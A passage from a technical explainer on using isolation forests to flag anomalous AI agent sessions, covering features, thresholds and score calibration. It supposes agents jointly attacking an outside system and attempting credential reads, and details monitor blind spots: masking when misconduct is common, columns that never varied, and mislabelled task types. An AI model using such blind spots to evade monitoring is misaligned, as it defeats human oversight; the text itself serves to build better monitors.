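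These results assume that each tree uses all the records. With subsamples, the relevant n is the number of anomalies in one tree's subsample. The faulty script from the previous section accounts for 14,000 sessions in the reference data, but a typical subsample would contain only two or three of them, so the n² is less worrying than it looks. The proofs also cover only one feature, and Zheng and colleagues tested their conclusions about the kinds of anomaly on small artificial datasets of 20 points each.

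Subsampling does not help once misconduct is common. Suppose 1,200 agents work on one job and 700 of them join the same attack on an outside system. If the operator fits a forest to the records of that run, an average subsample contains 149 attackers and 107 others. If a feature separates the two groups by a wide gap and its values are evenly spaced within each group, a typical attacker scores about 0.48 and a typical well-behaved agent about 0.50. The forest would correctly mark the agents that stayed out of the attack as slightly more unusual, because they are the minority.

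A forest fitted to earlier, ordinary runs could still give the attackers high scores. Counting how many sessions change in the same way at the same time would also help, since 700 sessions changing together are easier to notice than one.

### Cuts along the axes

On a graph of two features, the standard forest makes only vertical or horizontal cuts. Cao and Xiang explain that these cuts can hide an anomaly that lines up with clusters of normal records along the axes.

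For example, suppose a session produces 400,000 output tokens in six minutes. Migrations produce that many tokens and ordinary sessions last that long, so neither number is unusual alone. To isolate the session by this combination, a tree has to split on both tokens and duration, in either order. The chance that eight splits include both features is about 24% with 12 features and 0.5% with 100. Unusual combinations therefore become harder to detect even faster than unusual single values as the number of features grows.

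The extended isolation forest changes the cuts. Donhauzer (2026), in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*, describes how it works. The software draws a random direction **n** and a random point **p** within the range of the current group, and sends a record **x** to the left if

(**x** − **p**) · **n** < 0

This produces a slanted cut that can involve every feature. A single cut on a combination such as "tokens minus a multiple of minutes" could isolate the fast session. The operator can also limit how many features each cut combines, and at the lowest setting the method becomes the standard forest. However, combining features makes their units matter again, because a weighted sum of tokens and failed calls is almost entirely tokens unless the operator rescales both.

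Slanted cuts do not remove the dimension problem. Donhauzer proposes letting the operator increase the forest's sensitivity to chosen features by giving them a larger variance in the random direction, then shows why this has little effect in data with very many features. Quadrupling one feature's variance raises its share of the total variance from 8% to 27% with 12 features, but only from 0.13% to 0.52% with 768, so the other 767 features still determine where nearly every cut goes.

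Donhauzer considers the extended forest particularly effective for high-dimensional data in which features depend on each other in complex ways. But Monemizadeh and Kiani (2025), in *Discrete Rotated Isolation Forest in High Dimensions*, say that both the standard and the extended forest often fail to separate anomalies reliably from normal data. They had a reason to stress these faults because they were proposing a replacement, but the arithmetic above supports their claim when few features are informative.

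SCiForest, which the inventors of the original method published in 2010, also uses slanted cuts with randomly chosen features and weights. They designed it to detect anomalies that form groups and anomalies that line up with the axes, both of which the original method handles poorly, as described above.

Another variant, iNNE, uses spheres instead of cuts. It draws a small subsample and surrounds each point with a sphere that reaches to its nearest neighbour, so spheres are larger where data are sparse. If a new record falls inside a point's sphere, the software compares that sphere's radius with the radius of the sphere around the point's nearest neighbour. If the radii are 10 and 2, the score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8. If they are equal, the score is 0. A record outside all the spheres scores 1. This method should do better on anomalies in gaps because the comparison is local, but it relies on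 distances and so has the same problems they have in data with many features.

Deep isolation forest passes the records through many neural networks with random weights and grows ordinary trees on the outputs. A straight cut on the output can correspond to a curved boundary in the original data. The networks need no training, and untrained language models did well in the sensor experiment, which suggests that this approach can work.

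Volume-based scoring still uses cuts parallel to the axes, but it scores a record by looking for a box that contains it, takes up much of the data's range and holds few other records. In the earlier example of a tree with 256 records, the range from 180 to 2,310 tool calls covers 92% of that feature's range but contains only the migration, so the density of records there is about 1/236 of the average. The box can cover the full range of every other feature, so irrelevant columns need not weaken the result. But the software has to search across the features for informative splits, which takes more computation as the number of features grows.

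### When another method would serve better

In 2008, Liu and colleagues compared the isolation forest with ORCA (a fast distance-based method), the local outlier factor (which compares the density around a record with the density around its neighbours) and random forests. They found that the isolation forest performed well against these methods in accuracy and processing time, especially on large datasets. The comparison comes from the method's inventors and predates most neural-network detectors, but later researchers have continued to use the isolation forest as a standard baseline.

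An isolation forest can do well on average and still miss one kind of anomaly. The previous section described almost perfect results on Http, a set of network connections from the 1999 KDD Cup competition. Seldon, which makes software for deploying machine-learning models, ran an isolation forest on KDD Cup data containing several kinds of attack and found that it did poorly on one of them. The scores for that kind made it hard to choose a threshold without already knowing about the attack. Neither result transfers to agent sessions, for which there are only a few small tests.

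For a dozen features, a nearest-neighbour method is a reasonable alternative if the operator expects anomalies to fall in gaps in the data or form small groups. The operator has to rescale the features and keep k larger than the largest group worth finding. Scoring is also slower.

An autoencoder may suit data with many features that move together. It is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records, and a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. It could learn that tokens normally rise with duration, a pattern that the forest's random cuts find only by luck. But Hermary and colleagues warn that a capable network may also reconstruct anomalies well. They trained two networks, TimesNet and GPT4TS, to reconstruct normal sensor readings. Both networks beat the forest on raw readings on the PSM and WaDi datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.56. On PUMP and SWaT they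 scored 0.21 and 0.22, far below the forest, because they usually reconstructed the anomalous windows better than the normal ones.

If the operator knows what to look for, a plain rule is better than any of these. A rule that flags every session with more than 20 hosts always checks the host count, whereas a path through a twelve-feature forest has only an even chance of checking it. The reviewer also knows immediately why the session was flagged. Once a rule covers a feature completely, the operator may want to leave that feature out of the record, which gives the remaining features a larger share of the splits.

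## Choosing the features and the reference data

Before fitting the forest, the operator chooses which numbers go into each behaviour record and which past records serve as reference data. These choices have more effect than the number of trees on what the forest can detect. A badly chosen feature can make an ordinary session look strange, and a feature that never varies in the reference data has no effect on the score.

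### Counts, rates and ratios

Most features start as counts. The software groups the log lines by session. For each session, it counts the tool calls, failed calls and blocked actions, adds up the tokens, and calculates the duration from the first and last timestamps. Nearly all of these numbers grow with session length, so a record made only of counts mostly measures length.

Using rates instead of counts removes some of this effect. In the running example, the overnight migration had 188 failed tool calls and the ordinary session had one, but their failure rates were similar, at 8.1% and 7.1% of all tool calls.

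A ratio can also expose an unusual combination of values. The session in the previous section that produced 400,000 output tokens in six minutes averaged about 67,000 tokens a minute, compared with 517 in the ordinary session and 759 in the migration, so a single split on a tokens-per-minute column could isolate it.

Rates are unreliable when the denominator is small. A session whose only tool call fails has a failure rate of 100%, the same as a session with 50 failures in 50 calls. One remedy is to add the counts from an ordinary session, here 1 failed call out of 14, to every session's counts. The rate is then (failed calls + 1) ÷ (tool calls + 14), which is 13% for the first session and 80% for the second.

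### Which transformations change the splits

The chance that a random split falls in a gap between two values depends on the gap's share of the range. Converting minutes to seconds or adding a constant to every value does not change these shares. Taking logarithms keeps the records in the same order but changes the shares, and therefore the scores. The exact formula for one feature gives the size of this change for the five counts of failed calls used earlier.

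| Scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values, in any unit | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| log(1 + value) | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Rank from 1 to 5 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Ranks are a poor choice here because they completely remove the difference between 0 and 10. The logarithm is a compromise for very skewed counts. In a tree that includes the migration, it lowers the chance from 92% to 36% that a first split on tool calls isolates the migration, which leaves more splits for telling ordinary sessions apart. Its drawback is that it lowers the scores of the largest values and raises those of the smallest.

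According to the isotree software's manual page, *Create Isolation Forest Model*, an average score far below 0.5 may mean that the data are too skewed for uniform splits, although too few trees or too small a subsample can have the same effect. A sensible starting point is to take logarithms of tokens, durations and tool calls, which range over several orders of magnitude, and to leave small counts such as blocked actions as they are.

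The direction of a ratio also affects which sessions are easiest to isolate. Suppose four sessions make 1, 2, 3 and 30 tool calls per minute. The first split isolates the fastest session with a probability of 93%. If the operator records minutes per call instead, that probability falls to 31%, and the slowest session becomes the easiest to isolate. The operator should therefore write the ratio so that worrying values are large.

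### Categories and missing values

Some useful facts about a session are categories, such as the model version or the programming language. If the operator codes them as numbers, the forest treats version 3 as further from version 1 than version 2 is. According to MathWorks' manual page *IsolationForest*, the MATLAB function treats a numeric column as continuous unless the user declares it categorical. If a column has more than 64 categories, the function splits it approximately, which can reduce accuracy, so MathWorks drops a column of 254 neighbourhoods from its example on property sales.

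By default, isotree splits a categorical column by separating one category from all the others. A category that was absent from the tree's subsample always goes with the others, so a new tool name doesn't by itself shorten the path. If the operator chooses a different splitting method, isotree can send new categories to the smaller branch, which should raise their scores.

For a long list such as 90 tools, a single column can record how rare the session's rarest tool is. The value could be −log₁₀ of the fraction of reference sessions that used that tool, which is 0.3 for a tool used in half of them and 6.1 for a tool used in one in 1.4 million. This avoids adding 90 columns that would take splits from the other features, but the column doesn't record which tool it was.

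Missing values need similar care, because recording them as zeros would imply that nothing happened when the true value is unknown. The original method assumes that no values are missing. When one is, isotree can follow both branches and average the results, weighted by the share of reference records on each side, or it can follow the larger branch. Both options tend to make a session with a broken log look ordinary in the missing column. Adding a count of missing fields as a feature would preserve the evidence of a broken log, provided the count varies in the reference data.

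### Comparing like with like

Suppose the company runs 300 overnight migrations a day, or 0.3% of its sessions. A subsample of 256 sessions contains 0.77 of them on average, so a migration will usually look isolated even though hundreds happen every day.

Adding the task type as a thirteenth column does not help much. A path of eight splits has only a 47% chance of using it, and the subsample would still contain hardly any other migrations for comparison. Fitting a separate forest on the 4,200 migrations from the past two weeks works better, because 2,310 tool calls may be typical for a migration. Alternatively, the operator can keep one forest and divide each count by the median for its task type. In *TraceAegis*, Liu and colleagues also compare a run with patterns seen in earlier runs with the same objective, but they use extracted rules instead of an isolation forest.

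Separate forests need separate thresholds, and a task type with fewer than a few hundred records has too little data for its own forest. The task labels also have to be trustworthy. If a user can label any session a migration, a harmful session can go undetected because it is compared with records in which very high values are normal. Grouping sessions by something fixed before they start, such as the product feature the customer opened, is safer. If sessions were grouped by length, a runaway agent's session would be compared only with other long sessions.

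### Mixed traffic or only normal records

MathWorks distinguishes outlier detection, which looks for anomalies in the data used to fit the forest, from novelty detection, which fits the forest on data without anomalies and then looks for anomalies in new data. *One Class Splitting Criteria for Random Forests* (2016) also uses the name one-class classification for novelty detection, because the method learns only from normal examples. A monitor that compares today's sessions with the past two weeks of unfiltered traffic falls somewhere between outlier and novelty detection, because it looks for anomalies in new data but its reference data may also contain them.

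Filtering anomalies out of the reference data helps most when they are common enough to mask one another. Satellite, a public dataset of 6,435 records, is 32% anomalies. A standard forest fitted on all of it reached an AUC of 0.69 in *An Introduction to Isolation Forests*. A standard forest fitted only on normal records reached 0.81 in *Anomaly Detection Forest* (Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, 2020). The tests used different software and different test records, so the comparison is rough.

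In the running example, filtering would change almost nothing. Only 140 of the 1.4 million reference records deserved attention, so about 97.5% of trees would contain none of them even without filtering. Careful filtering would take a lot of reading for little benefit. Simply deleting the strangest sessions could do harm, because it would also remove legitimate migrations and so narrow the range of values that the trees can split.

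Experts disagree about how well an isolation forest works when the reference data contains no anomalies. The method's inventors, Liu, Ting and Zhou, wrote in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2012) that it still works well. Sternby and colleagues argue that it is less suited to this task, called novelty detection, because every leaf in the forest comes from a record in the reference data.

### Values beyond the reference range

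A forest fitted on the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 shows the problem. Every split value lies between 0 and 3, so a new value of 10 goes to the right at every split, exactly as 3 does. Its expected path length is

1/3 + 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.83

Since c(4) is 2.17, the score is 2^(−1.83/2.17), or about 0.56. A value of 1,000 would also score 0.56. When 10 was part of the reference data, it scored 0.70.

The default threshold can make this worse. If the user assumes the training data contain no anomalies, MathWorks' software sets the threshold to the highest training score and flags only scores above it. Here the highest training score is 0.56, so the software could never flag a new value, however large. With several features, a new record can still exceed the threshold by combining extremes from different reference records. In MathWorks' example with census data, the threshold is 0.86 and the software flags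 one new record.

*Isolation Forest in Novelty Detection Scenario* (2025) describes the placement of such distant points as arbitrary. Sternby and colleagues give the chance that a split on a feature isolates a new value above the reference maximum. It is the gap between the two largest reference values divided by the whole reference range, however far the new value lies above the maximum. For reference values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the chance is 1/3. If the largest values in a subsample were 175 and 180 tool calls and the smallest was 1, it would be 5/179, or about 3%.

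If no reference session contacted more than five hosts, the previous section's estimate for a session that contacted 40 is too optimistic, because that session follows the same path as one that contacted five.

False alarms can have the same cause. Sternby and colleagues point out that a leaf near the top of a tree comes from an uncommon but normal record. New normal records with similar values end up in that leaf, and so does an anomaly with a far more extreme value. They all get the same path length in that tree, so no threshold on that length could separate them.

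### Features that never varied

Suppose the company adds a column that counts attempts to read credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and the count is zero in all 1.4 million reference records. The forest cannot split on that column, so a session with 500 attempts gets the same score as an otherwise identical session with none. Operators are likely to add such columns because any value above zero would be alarming.

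An almost constant column is only slightly better. If one reference session in 10,000 has a value above zero, about 2.5% of trees can split on the column. By default, isotree uses up to 10,000 records per tree, which would raise the share to 63%, but the larger subsample would also increase masking.

### Rules for new extremes

The simplest remedy is to store each column's minimum and maximum in the reference data and flag any session with a value outside that range. This also works for columns that are constant in the reference data. For example, if no reference session contains a credential attempt, the maximum is zero and a single attempt exceeds it. A similar rule can flag any tool or host name that does not occur in the reference data.

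Range rules would raise few false alarms at the example company. As long as the traffic does not change, a new session has about a one in 1.4 million chance of exceeding the old maximum of a given column. With 100,000 sessions a day and twelve columns, the company should expect a little under one false alarm a day. Separate maxima for 20 task types would increase this to about 17 a day, because each type has less history. Rules for new names would raise more alarms whenever the company launches a tool, since every session that uses the tool would trigger one until the operator refreshes the reference data.

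A single huge value in the reference data can disable a range rule. With the migration included, the rule for tool calls would fire only above 2,310. Using the 99.99th percentile as the limit avoids this but produces about ten false alarms a day per column. Range rules also miss unusual combinations of ordinary values, and the forest may miss them too.

Liu and colleagues warn that hand-written rules take a lot of work and still leave gaps. Software can derive range rules automatically, so they take little work, but someone still has to think of recording credential attempts.

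### Injected examples and range penalties

The operator can also add artificial anomalies to the reference data, so that some splits fall beyond the ordinary values. If the ordinary values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the operator includes 10 as an artificial anomaly, a new value of 10 scores 0.70 again. If the operator includes 1,000 instead, almost every first split falls above 10 and leaves the new value grouped with the ordinary ones. Its score then drops to 0.47, below the 0.56 it gets with no artificial anomaly.

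A small injected value works best for a column that is always zero. If the artificial record has one credential attempt, any split on that column separates sessions with at least one attempt from those with none. If it has 50, a split separates a session with five attempts from those with none only when the split value is below five, which happens 10% of the time.

Injected records need to be fairly numerous to have an effect. If they make up 1% of the reference data, about 92% of trees contain at least one, but many trees contain several, which can mask one another if they are similar. Injected records also shift the scores of ordinary sessions. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* goes further by adding a supervised component. In a test on network intrusions, it compared well with support vector machines, another family of detectors. But supervision requires labelled examples, which a new service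 usually lacks.

A range penalty changes the scoring instead. isotree can subtract one from a record's depth if the distance between its value and the split value exceeds the full range of the group. For the values 0 to 3, the upper limit at the first split is never higher than 6, so 10 always incurs the penalty. Reducing its depth by one would raise its score from 0.56 to 0.77. A value of 1,000 would get the same score, so the penalty shows that a value is out of range but not by how much.

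The option is off by default. In *Isolation-Based Outlier Detection*, an earlier edition of the isotree manual, Cortes (2024) traces it to SCiForest, the variant with slanted cuts. The option can move the scores away from their usual centre of 0.5 and does not work with isotree's density-based scores. It has no effect on constant columns, because the trees never split on them.

### Anomaly-catching leaves

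Sternby and colleagues change how the trees are built. Their anomaly detection forest first splits each subsample near the middle, leaving 30% to 70% of the records on each side. Once a group holds no more than 10% of the subsample, the algorithm stops dividing it and instead picks split values just outside the group's range, so all the group's reference records go to one side and the other side becomes an empty leaf. A new record with an unfamiliar value can land in that leaf early and get a short path, while most normal records continue to the maximum depth of 13.

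They compared this method with the standard isolation forest on 14 public datasets, including medical records, handwritten digits and email traffic. For each dataset, they randomly split the data ten times into 70% training and 30% test data, removed the anomalies from the training part and fitted each method twice. They measured the AUC and the average precision. To calculate average precision, a reviewer reads down the list from the highest score, notes the precision at each anomaly and averages these values over all the anomalies.

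The new method had higher average precision on 11 of the 14 datasets. The table shows some of the largest gains and the main exceptions.

| Dataset | AUC, isolation forest | AUC, new method | Average precision, isolation forest | Average precision, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiotocography | 0.888 | 0.998 | 0.511 | 0.978 |
| Pendigits | 0.789 | 0.931 | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| ForestCover | 0.851 | 0.977 | 0.043 | 0.206 |
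| Smtp | 0.891 | 0.849 | 0.002 | 0.120 |
| Diabetes | 0.722 | 0.645 | 0.557 | 0.504 |
| Breast-w | 0.995 | 0.953 | 0.990 | 0.930 |

On Smtp, the isolation forest has the better AUC but would be nearly useless to a reviewer who can read only the top of the list. The new method ranks a few anomalies very high and others lower than the isolation forest does. But only about 0.01% of the records are anomalies, so the result depends on a handful of them.

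The standard isolation forest is the better choice for data like the Breast-w dataset, where the normal training records include a few extreme values. These values already give the forest short paths where the anomalies fall. They also widen the range of the training data, so fewer anomalies fall outside it. Sternby and colleagues suggest using a smaller subsample for such data.

Adding binary columns to the Cardiotocography dataset raised the new method's average precision from 0.815 to 0.978 but lowered the isolation forest's from 0.630 to 0.511. On a thyroid dataset, adding them made both methods perform worse.

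The experiment supports the new method for clean reference data. It does not measure how much clean data harms a standard forest, because the researchers did not fit any forest on the same records with the anomalies left in. They worked at Ericsson and were testing their own method. None of the datasets contains agent sessions.

Scoring takes about as long as with a standard forest, and fitting takes slightly longer. A bigger drawback is that the operator needs specialised software and has to choose the group size, the depth and how far outside the range a split may fall. By default, that distance is limited to one standard deviation of the feature in the full training data. If the training data contain no credential attempts, the standard deviation is zero and the published procedure cannot split on this feature. Recording the attempts as yes or no may avoid this, because two-valued features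 do not need the limit, but a rule that flags any attempt is simpler.

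## Giving the raw score a known meaning

A raw score ranks sessions, but an operator also needs to know how unusual a score of 0.7 is, and that differs from one forest to another. In the earlier examples, the outlying 10 among five values and the edge of a very large sample with no anomalies both scored about 0.7. The meaning also depends on the subsample size. A score of 0.7 corresponds to an average path of 5.3 splits with 256 records per tree, but 9.0 splits with isotree's default of 10,000.

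*Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores* (Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues, 2011) describes this as a general problem with anomaly detectors. A score that marks an outlier in one dataset can be ordinary in another, and two records in the same dataset can have the same score without being equally unusual. In the running example, a typical migration and a very strange bug fix could both score 0.7. The paper suggests that the problem received little attention because researchers usually tested how well detectors ranked records, which depends only on the order of the scores.

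The score formula uses only path lengths, so the score is not the probability that a session deserves attention. Suppose two services produce identical behaviour records, but all the odd sessions in the first are legitimate and a tenth of those in the second are attacks. With the same seed, their forests would give identical scores. The chance that a session scoring 0.7 deserves attention would still be zero in the first service and perhaps 10% in the second.

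Operators can give the score a meaning in several ways, from a fixed threshold that needs no data to methods that need hundreds of reviewed sessions.

### The fixed cut at 0.5

By default, scikit-learn flags every record with a raw score above 0.5, a rule that scikit-learn's documentation attributes to the original paper. The signs are easy to get wrong. The function `score_samples` returns the raw score with a minus sign, so lower values are more abnormal. The function `decision_function` then subtracts an offset:

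decision value = −(raw score) − offset

With the default offset of −0.5, a raw score of 0.7 gives a decision value of −0.7 + 0.5 = −0.2, and a raw score of 0.44 gives +0.06. The software labels negative values −1, for outliers, and all others +1. Sorting sessions by decision value from high to low therefore puts the most ordinary ones first.

The documentation justifies the cut by saying that normal records score close to 0 and outliers close to −1. This is misleading, because raw scores never fall below about 0.29 with standard settings. The cut flags every record that is easier to isolate than average.

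The one-feature formula gives an idea of how many records the rule can flag. Among 256 evenly spaced values, a value with i others on its left has an expected path length of H(i) + H(255 − i) if there is no height limit. The 42 values at each end have expected path lengths below c(256), so they score above 0.5. The rule would therefore flag 84 of the 256 values, or about a third, in data with no anomalies. At that rate, the example company would flag 33,000 sessions a day. The share may be much smaller for real behaviour records, but the operator can find out only by scoring some.

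### The contamination setting

Instead of accepting the default, the user can give scikit-learn a contamination value, the assumed share of anomalies in the reference data, which must be above 0 and no higher than 0.5. According to *sklearn/ensemble/_iforest.py*, the source code of scikit-learn's isolation forest, the software grows the trees, then scores all the reference records and sets the offset at the matching percentile of the negated scores. Suppose there are ten reference records, the two highest raw scores are 0.72 and 0.60, and the contamination is 0.1. The 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from −0.72 to −0.60, so the software sets the offset to −0.612. Only the record with a raw score of 0.72 has a negated score below the offset.

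The contamination setting has no effect on the trees or the ranking. It determines how many records the software flags, so choosing a value is a decision about workload, although the name suggests a fact about the data. A contamination of 0.0001, the true share in the running example, would flag about ten sessions a day, but they would be the right ten only if the forest ranked sessions perfectly. In the earlier scenario, the monitor had to flag 200 sessions to catch eight of the ten, which requires a contamination of 0.002, twenty times the true share.

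The threshold can be too high for new records because the percentile is calculated from the records used to fit the forest. An extreme record scores higher if some trees contain it. For example, the value 10 scored 0.70 when it was included in the reference data and 0.56 when it was not. With 1.4 million reference records this hardly matters, since fewer than 2% of them appear in any of the 100 subsamples. In a forest fitted on 300 sessions of a rare task type, each record appears in about 85 of the 100 trees, and the software would probably flag a smaller share of new sessions than it was set to flag.

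Operators who want the setting to match the true share of anomalies will have trouble estimating that share. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, say that no good methods existed for doing so. They propose one that combines the scores of several detectors to produce a probability distribution for the share. On 22 datasets, thresholds based on the distribution's mean worked better than several alternatives. But the method uses no labels, so it can only estimate how many records look anomalous. If most strange sessions are legitimate, as in the running example, the estimate may be far from the number that deserve attention.

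### What happens when the rate is right, and when it is wrong

Knowing the true rate of anomalies does not make the flags accurate. *AICCE* (Rahman, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses language models to check whether network packets comply with IPv6, a standard for sending data over the internet. It compares the system with an isolation forest that has standard settings and a threshold set to match the known share of violations.

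On 500 test packets, the forest had a precision of 0.427 and a recall (the share of violations it caught) of 0.38. These figures and its accuracy of 0.774 imply that the test set held 100 violations and that the forest flagged 89 packets, 38 of them correctly. Flagging 89 packets at random would catch about 18 violations, so the forest did roughly twice as well as chance. A program that flagged nothing would have had a higher accuracy, 0.80. Many of the violations break a written rule, for example by putting too large a number in a field, which doesn't necessarily make a packet easy to isolate.

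The forest flagged 51 of the 400 compliant packets, a false-alarm rate of 12.75%. With the same error rates, the example company would get about 12,700 false alarms a day and catch about four of the ten sessions it should catch. Packets are a poor stand-in for agent sessions, but the calculation shows how much a result can depend on the share of violations in the test set, which here is one in five.

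In *Impact of Inaccurate Contamination Ratio on Robust Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Nkashama and colleagues (2024) gave three detectors, including an isolation forest, a range of wrong contamination settings on six datasets, mostly of network attacks. Contrary to their expectation, accuracy mostly did not fall as the setting moved away from the true ratio, and sometimes a wrong value gave better results. Accuracy did fall for all three detectors on credit-card fraud and for the isolation forest on a set of simulated network traffic.

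This finding is only partly reassuring, because the test sets contained roughly equal numbers of normal and anomalous records. On a balanced test set, a threshold that flags 5% of normal records and 60% of anomalies has an accuracy of 77.5%. If a higher contamination setting raises these shares to 10% and 75%, accuracy rises to 82.5%. In the running example, the same change would double the false alarms from about 5,000 to 10,000 a day and catch, on average, one or two more of the ten sessions that matter. *Anomaly Detection* (2021), a critique of how researchers evaluate detectors, also notes that the assumed contamination moves the threshold and so directly changes the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number.

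### Quantiles of past scores

An operator can avoid guessing a rate by comparing each new score with past ones. The company could set aside one day's records, score them with the finished forest and use the 99.8th percentile as its threshold. As long as traffic stays the same, this flags about 200 sessions a day, whatever scores the forest produces. The contamination setting uses the same calculation, but here the records were not used to fit the forest.

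The precision of a high quantile depends on how many records lie above it. With 10,000 held-out scores, the 99.8th percentile has only 20 scores above it, and chance variation in that number is about √20, or 4.5. The company can expect about 155 to 245 flags a day. With 100,000 held-out scores, the range narrows to about 186 to 214.

### Scaling to "outlier probabilities"

Some methods convert scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that are meant to be read as probabilities. Kriegel and colleagues say the converted score should be close to 0 for normal records and clearly higher for outliers, and the conversion must never reverse the order of two records. It may give many normal records the same value, because their order doesn't matter.

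Gaussian scaling is one such method. It takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the scores and calculates

outlier probability = max(0, erf((s − μ)/(σ√2)))

where erf is the error function. For a score above the mean, this is the chance that a normally distributed value lies closer to the mean than s does. Scores at or below the mean get 0.

The term "outlier probability" overstates how likely a session is to be an outlier. If scores follow a normal distribution, a session one standard deviation above the mean gets an outlier probability of 68%, although 16% of all sessions, or about 16,000 a day at the example company, score at least that high. At three standard deviations the outlier probability is 99.7%, and about 135 sessions a day would score above that level.

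*Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) describes another fault in the formula. Anomalies have high scores, which raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so the formula gives anomalies probabilities that are too low. Röchner and colleagues replace one or both quantities with estimates that a few extreme scores hardly affect. The median can replace the mean, and the normalised median absolute deviation (nMAD) can replace the standard deviation. The nMAD is the median of the scores' distances from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for a normal distribution.

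The five scores from the earlier example (0.50, 0.41, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.70) show the effect. Their mean is 0.496, with a standard deviation of 0.109, and their median is 0.47, with an nMAD of 0.089.

| Centre and spread | Outlier probability of the value 10 (score 0.70) | Outlier probability of the value 0 (score 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Median and nMAD | 0.99 | 0.26 |
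| Mean and nMAD | 0.98 | 0.04 |

Using the median and nMAD raises the anomaly's probability, but also that of an ordinary value. Combining the mean with the nMAD raises the anomaly's probability almost as much and leaves the ordinary value's probability close to zero.

Röchner and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger scale. They ran 11 detectors, including the isolation forest, on 21 real datasets, which gave 231 sets of scores. They compared ordinary Gaussian scaling with ten robust variants and with linear scaling to the range from 0 to 1. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 for an outlier, 0 for a normal record). They calculated it separately for outliers and normal records, because otherwise the many normal records would dominate the average.

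Ordinary scaling gave worse probabilities for outliers than for normal records on every measure. All the robust variants improved the Brier score for outliers but worsened their calibration, so the stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of outliers less closely. When the researchers gave equal weight to both groups and to three aspects of quality, the mean with the nMAD ranked first. The published comparisons pool all 11 detectors, so they do not show which variant is best for isolation forests. The 68% in the earlier example would be the same under any variant, because it follows from the formula and does not depend on how the operator estimates σ.

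### z-scores

Merlion, an open-source library for time series from the software company Salesforce, converts scores to a scale that many engineers know. Bhatnagar, Kassianik and colleagues (2021), in *Merlion*, describe the conversion. If F(s) is the share of past scores no higher than s, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the calibrated score for a positive raw score is

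z = Φ⁻¹((1 + F(s))/2)

A session at the 99.8th percentile gets z = 3.09, and one at the median gets 0.67. The software fits a smooth increasing curve between the past scores. This method reshapes the raw scores to follow a bell curve, so a given z always corresponds to the same share of past records. Gaussian scaling instead assumes that the raw scores already follow one. The chance of exceeding z in either direction is 2 − 2Φ(z). The paper mistakenly prints 2Φ(z) − 1, which is the chance of falling between −z and z.

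In their tests, Bhatnagar and colleagues used z-score thresholds of 3.5 on one collection of time series and 4.0 on another. These correspond to about one record in 2,150 and one in 15,800, or 47 and six of the company's sessions each day. A z-score is a quantile in other units, so estimating it takes just as much data, and 5,000 past scores are too few to locate z = 4.

Scores on a common scale can be averaged across detectors, even when their raw scores are very different. Bhatnagar and colleagues averaged the z-scores of three detectors, none of them an isolation forest, and compared F1 scores on four collections of time series. On average, the combination scored within 0.034 of the best single result, while the isolation forest scored 0.142 below it. They also refitted the detectors daily or hourly without updating the conversion to z-scores. This is risky with an isolation forest, because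 a refitted forest can give the same session a different raw score.

### Conformal tail probabilities

Quantiles, scaling and z-scores all use past scores without a precise guarantee for a finite number of records. Conformal inference supplies one. The operator keeps a calibration set of n normal records out of fitting, scores them with the finished forest, and gives each new record the tail probability

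p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

Statisticians call this a conformal p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula with the inequality reversed, because it is written for detectors in which low scores indicate outliers. That version can be applied directly to the output of scikit-learn's `score_samples`.

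The formula follows from ranking the new record's score together with the n calibration scores. If the new record is normal, and nothing distinguishes it from the others except that it came last, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. The chance that it is among the k highest is therefore k/(n + 1). If it is the kth highest, k − 1 calibration scores are above it, and the numerator adds 1 for the new record itself, so p is exactly k/(n + 1). A normal record therefore has probability k/(n + 1) of getting a p of at most k/(n + 1). Tied scores can only make p larger.

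Suppose the calibration set has nine scores: 0.41, 0.43, 0.44, 0.46, 0.47, 0.49, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.61. A new session that scores 0.53 has two calibration scores above it, so p = 3/10. A session that scores 0.57 has one, so p = 2/10. A session that scores 0.70 or 0.90 has none, so p = 1/10 in both cases.

The result holds for any scoring rule, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for the closely related problem of prediction. The guarantee therefore covers only false alarms, and a forest that scored sessions at random would satisfy it but catch almost no anomalies.

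A tail probability is also not the chance that the session is normal. If the company flags every session with p of at most 0.002, it should expect about 200 false alarms a day. Even if it caught eight of the ten sessions that matter, precision would be only about 4%.

The essential assumption is exchangeability: every order of the n + 1 records is equally likely. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that this is weaker than requiring the records to be independent with the same distribution. It still fails if, for example, the calibration set contains only weekdays and the new session is from a Sunday, or if the traffic has drifted since calibration.

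A calibration set drawn from unfiltered traffic will also contain a few harmful sessions. If these score high, they make p larger and alarms less likely. Suppose ten of 99,999 calibration records are harmful. A new session that scores higher than every normal record but lower than those ten gets p = 11/100,000 instead of 1/100,000.

### The limit set by the size of the calibration set

The numerator of the formula is at least 1, so p is at least 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration records, no session can get a tail probability below 0.001, however strange it is. On a day with 100,000 normal sessions, about 100 would share that minimum, and the operator would have to rank them by raw score, which is still available. A tail probability of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 calibration records, and one in a million requires 999,999.

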